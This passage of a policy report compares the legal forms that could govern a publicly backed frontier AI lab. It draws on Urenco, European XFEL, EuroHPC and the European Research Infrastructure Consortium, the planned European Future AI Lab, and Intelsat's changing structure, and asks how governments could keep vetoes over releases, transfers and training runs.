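Urenco uses centrifuges to enrich uranium, mainly for nuclear power stations. The same technology can produce material for nuclear weapons. Urenco's founders wanted a company that could compete for customers, but none of them wanted the others to sell the technology freely. Their problem was therefore much closer to a frontier AI lab's than the one Airbus's founders faced.

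British, Dutch and West German ministers agreed in March 1969 to form a joint company, with each country building its own pilot plant, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE. The three states signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. In the treaty, published in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), the states agree to promote "joint industrial enterprises" that work on a commercial basis, rather than create an intergovernmental organization to enrich uranium. Each state can take an equal interest itself or nominate a commercial entity to do so, much as the United States used the company Comsat to take part in Intelsat.

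A Joint Committee with one representative from each government oversees the companies. The chair rotates every year, and every decision must be unanimous. The treaty lists the committee's powers, and all other powers remain with the companies under ordinary company law.

| Decision | Who decides under the treaty |
|---|---|
| Founding documents, the companies' composition and changes to either | Joint Committee |
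| Security classification and nuclear safeguards | Joint Committee |
| Transfers of technology, licences and exports of equipment or material outside the three countries | Joint Committee |
| Sites for major plants | The companies propose; the Joint Committee approves |
| Research that the governments fund jointly | Joint Committee approves the programmes |
| Clauses with major financial implications in the main contracts between the companies | Joint Committee approves, but only while they build the initial capacity |
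| Other matters, such as hiring and prices | The companies |

The committee can issue directives to implement its decisions, and the companies must carry them out. The governments decide reserved matters, so directors do not have to weigh national security against profit on them. The treaty also bans the companies from producing weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, and even a unanimous committee cannot lift that ban unless the treaty is amended.

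A government can have a veto over a company without owning shares in it. The British and Dutch states have long held a third of Urenco each, while two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, have shared the remaining third. The German government owns no shares but has the same vote on the committee as the other two governments, so it could reject a new owner even if both utilities wanted to sell. At EADS, by contrast, Germany had to find a buyer for Daimler's shares to preserve its influence.

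#### How a transfer of technology works

Suppose Urenco's managers want to build a plant in a fourth country. They prepare the business case, and the board decides whether the investment makes sense. The managers then need the Joint Committee's approval to send the technology abroad. Any of the three governments can refuse, even if the plant would be profitable. Article IX also lets the governments negotiate a joint agreement with the host country.

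When Urenco planned an American plant, the three governments signed an agreement with the United States in Washington in 1992. A later treaty, published by the UK Government, describes that agreement as still covering the plant in Eunice, New Mexico. The three governments also signed the Treaty of Cardiff with France, after Urenco and the French company Areva had set up a joint venture for centrifuge technology. The preamble, in the UK Government's version, says that Areva would use the process for purposes other than weapons. The governments' powers did not stop Urenco from expanding, but each of these expansions required an agreement between governments as well as a business deal.

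#### The limits of the Almelo model

Business and politics overlap more than the table suggests. "Material" includes the enriched uranium that Urenco sells, so the governments can influence sales to customers outside the three countries. The committee can also take "appropriate measures" if technical or economic developments are likely to affect the business significantly, and a determined government could read that phrase broadly. The committee also has power over sites, one of the subjects most likely to cause a quarrel over jobs.

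Unanimity also works better for preventing new activities than for stopping existing ones. One government can block an export by withholding its consent, but all three must agree to a directive ordering the company to stop work. If a lab copied this rule and its model began to behave dangerously, one hesitant government could keep the others from ordering it to stop. Founders could avoid this by requiring fresh approval at each dangerous step, such as a very large training run, and by letting any one member order a short pause.

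Controlling official transfers does not prevent theft. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the centrifuge programme in the 1970s, took designs that later helped Pakistan to build nuclear weapons. Model weights are far easier to copy than a centrifuge plant. A joint committee would therefore need to set security standards and check that the lab met them, as well as decide who could have the technology.

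The treaty nonetheless still has the same three parties as when it took effect on 19 July 1971, according to Verdragenbank's *Collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process*. Any of them has been free to leave on one year's notice since 1981. A departing state would remain bound by the treaty's security rules and safeguards until the parties agreed on arrangements to continue them.

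### European XFEL: a research company with a treaty attached

European XFEL, which runs a large X-ray laser near Hamburg, is better evidence than Urenco that the company form can work for publicly funded science, because Urenco sells a product and a research lab may never make a profit. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Bekanntmachung des Übereinkommens über den Bau und Betrieb einer Europäischen Freie-Elektronen-Röntgenlaseranlage* (2014) contains the convention on the laser's construction and operation, signed on 30 November 2009.

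The convention entrusts the laser to a GmbH, which is governed by German law except where the convention provides otherwise. Each government designates a suitable body as shareholder, so it does not have to hold the shares itself, and promises grants to cover that body's contributions. The company's articles are an annex to the convention, so the governments negotiated its internal rules along with the treaty.

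European XFEL, a German limited liability company (GmbH), has a management board and a Council, which is also the shareholders' assembly. Governments determine how to appoint and remove their delegates to the Council. European XFEL calls the Council its supreme organ, and under German law a GmbH's shareholders can instruct its managers. A government delegate can therefore take part in ordinary company decisions as well as political ones, whereas Urenco has a separate committee for political decisions. European XFEL's arrangement is simpler, but it gives governments more opportunities to interfere in management.

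A single government's clearest veto is over money. The convention caps construction costs at €1,082 million in 2005 prices, and only a unanimous Council can change that figure. Germany promised €580 million and free use of the site, while Russia promised €250 million and Slovakia €11 million. Slovakia, which pledged only about 1% of the total, could therefore block an increase that Germany was willing to pay for. If costs threaten to exceed the cap, the Council has to order savings. Requiring unanimity to raise the cap protects small contributors to a building project with a fixed design, but it would be a bad rule for an AI lab, whose computing costs could rise several times over within a few years.

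The most useful lesson for AI founders may be that a treaty above a company need not delay the work until every parliament has ratified it, if the governments are willing to apply it provisionally. The European XFEL convention applied provisionally from the day of signature but did not formally enter into force until 1 December 2018, according to the United Nations' *Convention concerning the construction and operation of a European X-Ray Free-Electron Laser* (2020). By then the laser had been serving researchers for more than a year. Some constitutions restrict provisional application, and a government may reasonably hesitate to spend billions on a commitment that is only provisional.

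Britain declared that its shareholder in the X-ray laser company would not breach the company's confidentiality rule by disclosing information that the Freedom of Information Act compelled it to release, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. This exception matters little for an X-ray laser, but an AI lab would need to know before its first board meeting which national disclosure laws could apply to the papers its shareholders held.

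The convention for FAIR, an accelerator centre in Germany, entrusts the project to a German company with government-designated shareholders. Its text, published in Suomen säädöskokoelma, uses almost the same words on this point as the European XFEL convention.

### Can a company keep dangerous decisions with governments?

The strongest case against a company owned by states starts with directors' duties. Suppose a lab has built a model that would earn billions but could help attackers break into power grids. A director who votes to withhold it may have to justify the decision as good for the company. Directors can often do this, since a disaster would bring lawsuits and ruin the lab's reputation. But if most of the damage would fall on other people and the company would probably survive it, the directors' duty to the company may favour releasing the model. A government that nominated two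 of the twelve directors could not simply order them to vote against release.

Governments may also use their influence for the wrong purposes, as the history of Airbus shows. Governments negotiated the original division of work, according to Université populaire de Toulouse, with the cockpit going to France, the fuselage to Germany and the wings to Britain. The 1969 agreement also asked the manufacturers to seek a balanced split of equipment work, with possible compensation if they failed. IRSEM records that Ville spent more than twenty years discussing what the compensation clause meant. In 2012 merger talks between EADS and Britain's BAE Systems collapsed, reportedly because Germany feared that the new group would sideline it, according to The Local's *Berlin and Paris revamp strategic EADS holdings* (2012). Britain worried about too much state influence. The location of the headquarters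 was also a matter of national balance, and FlightGlobal expected the 2012 reform to end Munich's role as joint headquarters with France. Tan and colleagues, who propose a lab on the Airbus model, expect considerable political interest in the lab's decisions.

States can have the same quarrels over sites and contracts in a treaty council, but CERN's founders gave such disputes a formal venue and a voting rule. In a company, a government may instead privately pressure directors who are supposed to act for the company, and the other shareholders may not find out.

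The Treaty of Almelo offers a good solution to the problem of directors' duties. If a treaty requires governments' consent before the lab releases weights, licenses its technology abroad or admits a new owner, the directors no longer have the final say on those matters. They can pursue the company's interests within the limits the governments have set. Founders should also write these limits into the company's statutes, because a treaty binds states, and in some countries it has no effect on a company until the legislature or the company's own rules put it into effect.

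The Almelo treaty is a less convincing answer to quarrels over jobs. Its founders reserved decisions on plant sites, as well as technology transfer, for governments, so a member could in principle withhold consent on security matters until it got a factory. A lab's founders should settle the first sites in the founding deal and leave later ones to the board, unless a site raises a real security concern. They should also agree on a way to settle disputes for good. Under the text published by the UK Government, any of the three governments can demand arbitration if talks fail, but another can prevent it by objecting on security grounds. At a frontier AI lab, a government could use that objection to block arbitration of the disputes most likely to matter.

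The hardest part is choosing which decisions to reserve for governments. A centrifuge plant has fairly clear points of danger, such as exporting a machine or enriching uranium beyond a certain level. At an AI lab, a routine engineering decision to give a model more computing power or access to the internet could turn out to be dangerous. If governments reserve every such decision, they will be running the lab by committee and will lose the speed they chose a company for. If they reserve only the sale and release of models, they will miss accidents that happen inside the lab. A workable list would probably combine releases and transfers with a few measurable triggers, such as the size of a training run or a failed safety test, and the committee would need to be able to update it without amending the treaty.

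## Public-private hybrids: what their founding acts say

A public-private hybrid makes public bodies and private firms members of the same organization, whereas Airbus and Urenco kept governments and managers apart. Membership does not always include a vote. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, has industry associations among its members, but only the European Commission and national governments vote on its board.

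### How the EU creates a Joint Undertaking

Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU set up Joint Undertakings to carry out its programmes for research, technological development and demonstration. Creating one that the EU itself joins takes a Council regulation, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) explains. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so no national parliament has to ratify it. For EuroHPC the procedure runs as follows:

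1. The Commission drafts the regulation, with the body's statutes as an annex.
2. The European Parliament and an advisory committee give their opinions. The Council has to ask for them but can ignore them. Parliament backed the current EuroHPC regulation by 643 votes to 9, according to Parltrack.
3. The Council, in which ministers from the member states vote, adopts the regulation by qualified majority. That means at least 55% of the states, with at least 65% of the EU's population.
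4. The private members accept the statutes in a letter.
5. The Commission runs the new body until it has a director and can manage its own budget.

The body then has legal personality. In every member state it has the widest legal capacity that national law gives to any legal person, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569*. EuroHPC has its seat in Luxembourg.

A single reluctant government cannot stop the Council from creating a Joint Undertaking, whereas CERN's members need unanimity even to admit a new state. That government does not have to take part or pay from its national budget, though some of its contributions to the EU budget will still fund the project.

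The EU has used this procedure for EuroHPC several times. The table shows the two founding regulations and the latest amendment.

| Legal act | Commission proposal | Council adoption | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First EuroHPC regulation | January 2018 | September 2018 | About 8 months |
| Replacement regulation | September 2020 | July 2021 | About 10 months |
| Amendment for AI gigafactories | July 2025 | January 2026 | 6 months |

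The replacement spent most of its ten months in the Council, which agreed its general approach only in late May 2021, according to European Sources Online's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*. Governments approved the amendment unanimously in a final written vote between 15 and 16 January 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026). These times are short by the standards of treaties, but nobody contested the proposals very strongly. A regulation that chose the site of a frontier lab, or decided who could release its models, would probably take longer.

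### Members, money and votes in EuroHPC

EuroHPC's members are the EU, the participating states and private associations. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) allows a country outside the EU to take part if it is associated with one of the EU programmes that fund EuroHPC, such as Horizon Europe. Britain joined this way in 2024. The regulation names two private associations as eligible members: ETP4HPC, which represents the supercomputing industry and researchers, and DAIRO, which does the same for data, AI and robotics. A company that makes chips or trains models therefore takes part through one of these associations.

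The EU may provide at most half of the money that EuroHPC commits, and the other members must provide the rest. The EU also covers the administrative costs. Each participating state can veto the use of its own national money for applicants established on its territory. If Finnish and Polish laboratories won a joint grant, for example, Poland could refuse to fund the Polish one but could not stop Finland from funding its own. This gives some reassurance to parliaments that worry about losing control of national funds, but it would be awkward for a lab that needs one large budget, because any state could refuse to fund its part of a project.

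The Commission casts half of the votes on the Governing Board as a block, and the participating states share the other half. On general administration, each state has an equal share, which would be 2% of all votes if there were 25 states. When the board decides on a supercomputer, the states' shares depend on their financial contributions. Neither the Commission alone nor all the states together can outvote the other side. A decision that needs three-quarters of all votes must have the support of the Commission and of states that hold at least half of the states' share. No single member has this much power in CERN's Council, where even the largest contributor has only one vote.

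Private members have no vote on EuroHPC's board, but they appoint some members of an advisory group on research and innovation. Each state appoints its own representative to the board and names the national body that will meet its obligations, according to a draft of the statutes by the Council of the European Union (2021).

EuroHPC's founders chose this division, and other Joint Undertakings give industry a much larger share of the vote. In the Chips Joint Undertaking, which funds semiconductor research, the Commission, the participating states and industry each have a third of the votes on general matters. In Clean Hydrogen, the Commission has half and associations of companies and researchers have the rest. An AI lab under the Clean Hydrogen rule could not release a model unless both the Commission and at least some of its private members agreed. That might be a useful check, but it would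 also let companies block a safety measure that cost them money. The EuroHPC rule looks safer for a lab that builds hazardous models, provided firms will still pay for something they cannot vote on.

A Joint Undertaking also has an end date. The 2021 regulation lets EuroHPC operate until 31 December 2033, although the EU's contribution comes from budgets that run only to 2027. The Council can extend that date with another regulation, but a researcher deciding whether to leave a private lab might prefer an employer like CERN, whose convention has no expiry date.

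### Staff and revenue

EuroHPC's regulation applies the EU's Staff Regulations and the related conditions of employment to its staff. These rules for EU officials set pay by grade and normally require EU citizenship, and they were not written for a market in which companies compete for a few hundred specialists. CFG says a Joint Undertaking can offer competitive salaries, which relies on the Council writing different employment rules into the founding act of a new one. CFG also says that EuroHPC imposed its restrictive conditions "voluntarily", but this understates how hard they are to remove, because EuroHPC's director cannot drop a rule that the Council has put in a regulation. A lab's founders would have to win the argument about pay before the Council votes, and ministers may be reluctant to defend paying a public body's engineers more than judges.

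The rules on revenue are more flexible. Many Joint Undertakings share a founding act, which sets general rules and adds particular ones for each body. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)87* lists chapters on the board, staff, liability, disputes and winding up. Under that act, a Joint Undertaking keeps any surplus unless its governing board decides to pay it to the members, and CFG notes that many reinvest it. An AI lab could license a model to hospitals, spend the income on more chips and, if the board agreed, later return some of it to the states and firms that had funded the lab.

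EuroHPC itself earns little this way. Under the 2021 rules it can sell up to a fifth of the EU's share of each machine's computing time for commercial use, and the fees go into its budget. The treaty also sets a limit. Article 187 is about carrying out research and demonstration programmes, so a lab that came to mostly sell AI services might no longer fit its legal basis. Licensing research results is probably fine. Founders who expect to compete with OpenAI for ordinary customers should consider a separate company for that business.

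### Gigafactories and firms controlled from abroad

EuroHPC's original rules suited supercomputers that public bodies buy and universities run. The Council widened them in 2024 to cover "AI factories", but the European Commission said in its 2025 proposal that even the most advanced of these will have at most 25,000 processors, enough only for "middle-range AI models". Gigafactories would need at least three to four times as many, or 75,000 to 100,000. The Commission said the existing rules could not fully support such facilities and proposed an amendment. It did not carry out an impact assessment because, it said, the changes were narrow and it had consulted governments, companies and banks.

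The amended rules create a hybrid below the hybrid. EuroHPC does not build or run a gigafactory itself. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), a consortium does so, and EuroHPC selects it and signs a contract with its coordinator. The process has several steps:

1. Member states that want a gigafactory on their territory commit themselves to paying their share if it wins, before EuroHPC asks for bids.
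2. EuroHPC and those states sign a joint procurement agreement, which contains the main terms of the call.
3. Public and private partners form a consortium for at least five years. They can sign a contract among themselves or found a new legal entity.
4. EuroHPC's Governing Board selects the winners.
5. The consortium's coordinator signs a hosting agreement with EuroHPC and represents the other partners.

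One or more of EuroHPC's other members must at least match any additional EU money for gigafactories. In return for its investment, the EU owns a share of the computing time, which it passes on to European start-ups, according to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026). This is a cheap way to get public access to a large machine, but it leaves daily control with the consortium. The choice in the third step matters to anyone who later has a claim, because a new legal entity can be sued in its own name, whereas if the partners have only a contract among themselves, the claimant must work out which of them was responsible.

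#### Who counts as European

The limits on foreign firms depend mainly on control. A consortium's coordinator must have its headquarters in the EU and be controlled by people or companies established there. The regulation defines "control" using the EU's anti-money-laundering rules, which trace control through chains of companies to whoever ultimately holds it. The Irish subsidiary of an American cloud company would therefore fail the test, even though it is an EU company.

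That subsidiary could still join a consortium as an ordinary partner if EuroHPC had signed a cooperation agreement with the United States. Such an agreement sets out whether firms controlled from a given country can join a consortium and whether they can use the finished gigafactory. Open Future also reports that consortia must follow a "majority ownership" rule and that high-risk vendors cannot supply the facilities.

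These rules could also exclude companies from partner countries. Britain and Norway take part in EuroHPC, but a gigafactory's host must be established in an EU member state, and a British-controlled firm does not qualify as a coordinator. If Britain paid into a lab with the same rules, its companies could not lead the lab's largest project. CFG wants Britain, Switzerland and Canada to be founding members of its lab, so the lab's founding act would need a wider definition of "European" than the one in these rules.

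The control test addresses the risk that a foreign government will order a company to cut off access, as the United States ordered Anthropic to do to its foreign users in June 2026. It doesn't address dependence on foreign chips. The amended regulation calls for EuroHPC to rely on a European supply chain only "as far as possible", and for the most advanced processors this is possible only to a small extent.

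#### From legal basis to construction

The amendment took effect on 20 January 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The call for bids opened on 30 July (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Lidl's owner, were among the companies competing for a site (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Digitale Souveränität*). Stanciuc (2026) judged in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that the plan had stalled by mid-November.

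It took six months to change the law and another six to ask for bids. Von der Leyen had announced the gigafactories in February 2025, and the Commission had already invited informal proposals between April and June. Any public body would have to agree on sites, power and national contributions, so most of the delay since January is not due to the Joint Undertaking's legal form. But the delay does show that the date a legal act takes effect is a poor measure of how soon a lab can train a model.

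### The European Research Infrastructure Consortium

In July 2008 the Commission proposed another EU legal form for shared science, the European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC). Countries that wanted to run a research facility together usually either set up a national company or association or signed a treaty, and the Commission thought neither worked well. A national form put all the partners under one country's law and lacked the tax exemptions of an international organization. A treaty could provide those exemptions but took years to negotiate and ratify. A Joint Undertaking did not suit the many facilities that belong only to the countries that use them, because the EU joins a Joint Undertaking and helps pay for it.

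The Council adopted the ERIC regulation in June 2009. Since then, a group of countries has been able to draw up statutes and apply to the Commission, which checks them and gives the consortium legal personality by a decision. The group must include at least one EU member state and two other countries that are EU members or associated with EU research programmes. The first ERIC, which runs the SHARE survey of health and ageing, began in March 2011, almost two years after the regulation. Governments need time to negotiate statutes even if no parliament has to ratify them.

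| Feature | Joint Undertaking | ERIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates it? | The Council, by regulation | The Commission, by a decision on the countries' application |
| Is the EU a member? | Yes | It does not have to be |
| Can industry join? | Yes, through associations in EuroHPC | No; members are states and intergovernmental organizations |
| Who sets employment terms? | The founding act; EuroHPC uses the EU's staff rules | Mostly the ERIC itself, under national law |
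| Can it earn money? | Yes, within its research purpose | Only through limited activities close to its main task |

The ERIC is strictly a public form, though people often group it with hybrids. Its one real advantage over EuroHPC for an AI lab is the freedom to set pay. It would suit countries that wanted to share a facility for testing companies' models. A lab that hoped to raise private money or fund itself through licence fees would struggle, because firms cannot become members and an ERIC must carry out its main task on a non-economic basis.

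### The legal comparison behind CFG's choice

CFG asked The Good Lobby, a Brussels non-profit, to compare legal models for a "CERN for AI". The Good Lobby compared CERN, the nuclear community Euratom, the European Research Council (ERC), EuroHPC, the ERIC and imec, a Belgian non-profit research centre for microchips. It found that a Joint Undertaking would best meet CFG's seven requirements if its founders adapted it to the lab's needs. CFG calls this finding preliminary. The table compares each requirement with EuroHPC's record and the general rules for Joint Undertakings.

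| CFG's requirement | How well a Joint Undertaking meets it |
|---|---|
| Flexible hiring and pay | Possible in a new founding act, but EuroHPC uses the EU's staff rules |
| Money from the EU, states and firms | Well; the EU can pay up to half in EuroHPC |
| Commercial work as well as research | Partly; the treaty basis is research and demonstration |
| Sharing benefits among states and firms | Well; a board can decide to distribute a surplus |
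| Public control alongside private partners | Well in EuroHPC, less well where industry has a third or half of the votes |
| Like-minded countries outside the EU as full members | Partly; EuroHPC requires association with EU programmes, and the gigafactory rules limit foreign-controlled firms |
| Quick to set up | Well compared with a treaty |

CFG rejected the treaty organization because it considered it too slow, and the ERC because it is not a legal entity and cannot work with private partners in the way a lab would need. Both objections are fair. The larger weakness is that CFG's list of candidates includes no company owned by several states. Imec, a national non-profit, comes close, but Urenco and European XFEL would have been stronger alternatives to compare. A company can set its own salaries and sell its products, and the convention for European XFEL applied provisionally from the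 day governments signed it. CFG's evidence is therefore much stronger for choosing a Joint Undertaking over CERN's form than for choosing one over a company.

The seven requirements also omit most of what would matter after an accident, including which court could hear a claim, who would pay and who could order the lab to stop a training run. Elsewhere in its blueprint, CFG proposes a board to oversee scaling and deployment, and a plan that would tighten governance when models reach agreed thresholds. But it did not include these safety measures in its criteria for the legal form, and a form that is quick to set up might be poorly suited to them.

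#### Ten months, and 36 staff

By November 2018, ten months after the Commission proposed it, EuroHPC legally existed and its board could meet. CFG's best evidence for speed is that EuroHPC was operational by then, but the Commission still ran it, and EuroHPC gained control of its own budget only in September 2020, 32 months after the proposal. An AI lab could also start work under a temporary manager, though recruits might be less keen to join before they knew who their director would be.

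The European Court of Auditors reports, in a passage that CFG quotes in a footnote, that EuroHPC recruited 21 more people in 2023, bringing its staff to 36, after "significant difficulties" in meeting its target. Parltrack puts EuroHPC's budget for 2021 to 2033 at €8 billion. EuroHPC told the auditors that it had too few administrators to handle the recruitment and that specialists were scarce. CFG instead blames EuroHPC's administrative troubles on unclear governance and recommends a sharper division of hiring powers between the board and the director. That might help, but it does not follow from what the auditors reported.

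A staff of thirty-six is less worrying for EuroHPC than it would be for a lab, because EuroHPC buys supercomputers and awards grants, while national computing centres operate the machines and employ the engineers. CFG's design includes in-house teams that build large models, and they would need hundreds of the specialists whom EuroHPC struggled to find in much smaller numbers. The auditors' figure is from 2023 and cannot separate the effect of the legal form from the shortage of candidates. It is still direct evidence on CFG's first requirement, and it counts against the body that CFG uses to show that the model works.

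### The European Future AI Lab

The European Future AI Lab will test these ideas soonest. It comes from the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to the Élysée, they plan to pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. Telecompaper calls it a public-private venture and expects it to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

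The lab will be a non-profit. Private partners have announced an initial commitment of €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), and governments are to contribute computing time. If the total of over €1 billion includes this private money, most of the funding is private, which would be unusual for a lab that governments present as a sovereign project. EuroHPC, by contrast, gets most of its money from the EU and the participating states.

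Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary written by AI agents from a report in FrenchWeb, puts the lab's computing time at 100 million GPU hours a year. This figure needs confirmation. If correct, it is equivalent to about 11,400 processors running all year without a break. That is less than half the size of the largest AI factories, which the Commission considers adequate only for middle-range models, though newer chips would narrow the gap somewhat. The lab could do a great deal of useful research, but it would struggle to train a model as large as those of the leading American companies. Le Fil IA reports that the lab will study new architectures, such as models of the physical world, which would be a sensible use of a smaller machine.

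EFAI probably grew out of the Frontier AI Initiative, an earlier European plan for a non-profit lab. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists "world models" among that plan's early priorities, along with reinforcement learning, AI agents and physical AI. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) welcomed the public-private non-profit form because it would protect researchers from commercial pressure to release models early. CFG also describes an intention to hand over "incubated champions" once private capital can take over. If EFAI has inherited that intention, its statutes will need to specify which assets can leave. A spin-off that took a model's weights would remove them from the governments' control, and the lab's non-profit status would not by itself prevent that.

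#### What EFAI has not settled in public

No founding act or statutes for EFAI appear to be public yet, so it is unclear what legal form the lab will take, where it will have its seat, whether the private partners will be members or only funders, and how voting will work. The terms "non-profit" and "public-private" do not settle these questions, because they fit several legal forms. A foundation has no owners, so whoever appoints its board controls it. An association has members who vote, and a company can be a non-profit if its statutes forbid it to distribute profits. Each of these forms exists in most of the seven countries, under slightly different rules.

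Judging by the timetable, the seven governments are most likely to register a non-profit under one country's law, which can take weeks, or to start the work inside an existing institution and found a permanent body later. Their target, the second quarter of 2027, falls four to seven months after the launch. The first EuroHPC regulation took about eight months from proposal to adoption, and even the gigafactory amendment, which only adjusted an existing body, took six. A new Joint Undertaking could hardly be ready in time unless the Commission already had a draft and the Council hurried. A new treaty would take longer still, although governments could apply one provisionally. An ERIC could not admit the private partners as members. The founders may, however, miss their date.

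If the founders choose a national non-profit, the lab will look more like imec than like CERN or EuroHPC. It could set its own salaries and would have no immunity from ordinary courts. The country where it registered would write the law that governs it, and the other six would depend on whatever powers the statutes gave them. Their strongest influence might come from supplying computing time. A government that supplies it year by year can stop, much as France and Germany could refuse to lend Airbus the money for its next aircraft. But to prevent one risky training run, a government would have to threaten the whole lab. The founders could give the states a more targeted power by writing conditions on large runs, security and the release of weights into the contracts for computing time, which they must negotiate before the lab opens anyway.

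## Intelsat: one venture under three legal forms, 1964 to 2001

The governments behind EFAI may start under a temporary structure and choose a permanent one later, as Intelsat's founders did in 1964. Intelsat owned and ran satellites that carried international telephone calls and television. Its legal form changed twice in almost four decades, while its task changed little. CERN and Urenco, by contrast, differ from each other in both, so it is hard to know which difference explains their records.

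| | 1964–1973 | 1973–2001 | From 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Joint venture under two agreements | Treaty organization | Private company, plus a small treaty body |
| Legal personality | None | Yes, under the treaty | Yes, under company law |
| Who owned the satellites? | The members jointly | Intelsat | The company and its subsidiaries |
| In whose name were contracts? | Usually that of Comsat, a US company | Intelsat's | The company's |
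| Whom could an outsider sue? | Unclear, perhaps every member | Intelsat, unless it was immune | The company |

### 1964: a venture that did not exist in law

Intelsat began with two agreements, which opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964. One, between governments, set the venture's aims and main rules. The other, the Special Agreement, was between the bodies that would pay for the satellites. Each government could sign the Special Agreement itself or designate a public or private telecom operator to sign it. France signed for itself, Japan designated the company Kokusai Denshin Denwa, and the United States designated the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat). This let governments settle policy while the operators that expected to use the system paid for it.

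Neither agreement created a legal person. Under the texts published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the signatories of the Special Agreement owned the satellites "in undivided shares", so each owned a fraction of every satellite. A committee of their representatives set policy, and equipment contracts above $500,000 needed its approval. Unless the committee directed otherwise, Comsat chose the contractors and signed the contracts in its own name.

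Lyall (1996), in *Privatisation and International Telecommunications Organisations*, calls early Intelsat an association of joint-venturers and stresses that no country's company law governed it. There was no corporation, although people sometimes describe Intelsat as one with states as shareholders. A member's quota was its share of the costs and the equipment, and the member with by far the largest quota was a private company. The legal form matters because shareholders normally have limited liability, and Intelsat's members did not. The American delegation to a 1969 conference on Intelsat's future accepted that the participants were liable to outsiders for the venture's obligations (INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference, *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference*, 1969).

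The conference papers also show how awkward this arrangement had become. Comsat signed contracts "on behalf of" Intelsat, but most members of a working group on legal status thought the phrase meaningless because Intelsat had no legal existence. The contracts did not name Intelsat's other members, who might therefore be unable to enforce them except through Comsat. The majority complained that, in practice, sovereign states depended on a private company under local law. If an Intelsat vehicle injured someone, the victim might have to sue all the vehicle's owners together, and foreign governments among them could claim immunity.

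The Americans wanted to keep the joint venture. They argued that one member could act as agent for the rest, as in many international businesses, and that suppliers might hesitate to deal with a new entity unless they could also hold its members liable. They also warned that a separate entity would owe tax in some countries unless exempted, and that Comsat might lose tax deductions. The majority answered that CERN and other organizations with legal personality had found contractors without difficulty. The point about suppliers was reasonable, since a claim on a dozen governments may be worth more than a claim on a body with few assets. But the United States also had an interest in a form that left an American company in charge.

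### Comsat: the largest member and the manager

Congress provided for Comsat in the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, and the company was formed on 1 February 1963, according to its own history, COMSAT (1978). According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US Defense Department favoured private ownership because it expected legislation for a public body to take longer. The State Department wanted public ownership for diplomatic reasons, and the Justice Department feared a private monopoly. Comsat became a private company with some state influence. Telecom carriers and the general public each held half the shares and had six of the 15 board seats. The President appointed the other three directors.

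Three directors could not control the board, but the US government had other means of influence. Lyall notes that all the directors had to be US nationals. The State Department also supervised Comsat's dealings with foreign governments and international bodies, which led to an "instructional process" for Comsat's conduct in Intelsat, according to The IT Law Wiki. Governments planning to join an AI lab through a national company could copy this process, since a power to instruct the company on specific votes may be worth more to them than a few board seats.

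Comsat held the largest quota and also managed the system. It prepared budgets, selected contractors, collected the other members' payments and operated the satellites. It had 61% of the votes at first, because votes were proportional to quotas. (Forethought gives 60.1%, but the quotas annexed to the Special Agreement add up to 100% only if Comsat's is 61%.) Newcomers could receive no more than 17% in total, so Comsat would always keep a small majority.

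The other members had some protection, because Comsat needed the support of members with a further 12.5% of the votes for the most important decisions, including budgets, large contracts and its own fee as manager. If the committee failed to agree within 60 days on certain matters needed to complete the basic system, 8.5% was enough. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Comsat could then go ahead on those matters without European support.

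Members based their contributions on an estimated cost of $200 million, and each could decline to pay for anything beyond that. If one declined, others could pay its part and take a larger quota. This would suit an AI lab better than European XFEL's rule, under which one small contributor can block an increase in the spending limit.

The joint venture worked quickly. The intergovernmental agreement needed only two governments to take effect, and it did so on the day it opened for signature. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969. But Comsat had ordered that first satellite before the agreements existed, so some of the speed came from America's technical lead.

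The allies had two reasons to accept such one-sided terms. Forethought reports that European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. The allies also had a promise of renegotiation. The agreement required the committee to recommend a permanent structure by January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months. The members were to aim to replace the agreement by January 1970.

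### 1973: the treaty organization

The replacement for the 1964 agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, three years after the target date. Negotiating it took three conferences and a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia. The 1964 agreement stayed in force until then, so Comsat remained manager during the delay.

The new Intelsat had legal personality, including the power to make agreements with states, as most of the working group had wanted. Its founding treaty, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), transferred ownership of the satellites from the members to the organization. As before, governments had one agreement and the operators they designated had another, but each group now had its own assembly.

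| Organ | Who sat on it | Votes | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | Governments | One each | Amend the treaty; give views on general policy; confirm the Director General |
| Meeting of Signatories | Operators, or governments that had signed for themselves | One each | Set general rules on charges and access; decide on raising the capital ceiling |
| Board of Governors | Operators with large investments, and groups of smaller ones | Mostly by use of the system | Plan and run the satellites; approve budgets and contracts; appoint the Director General |

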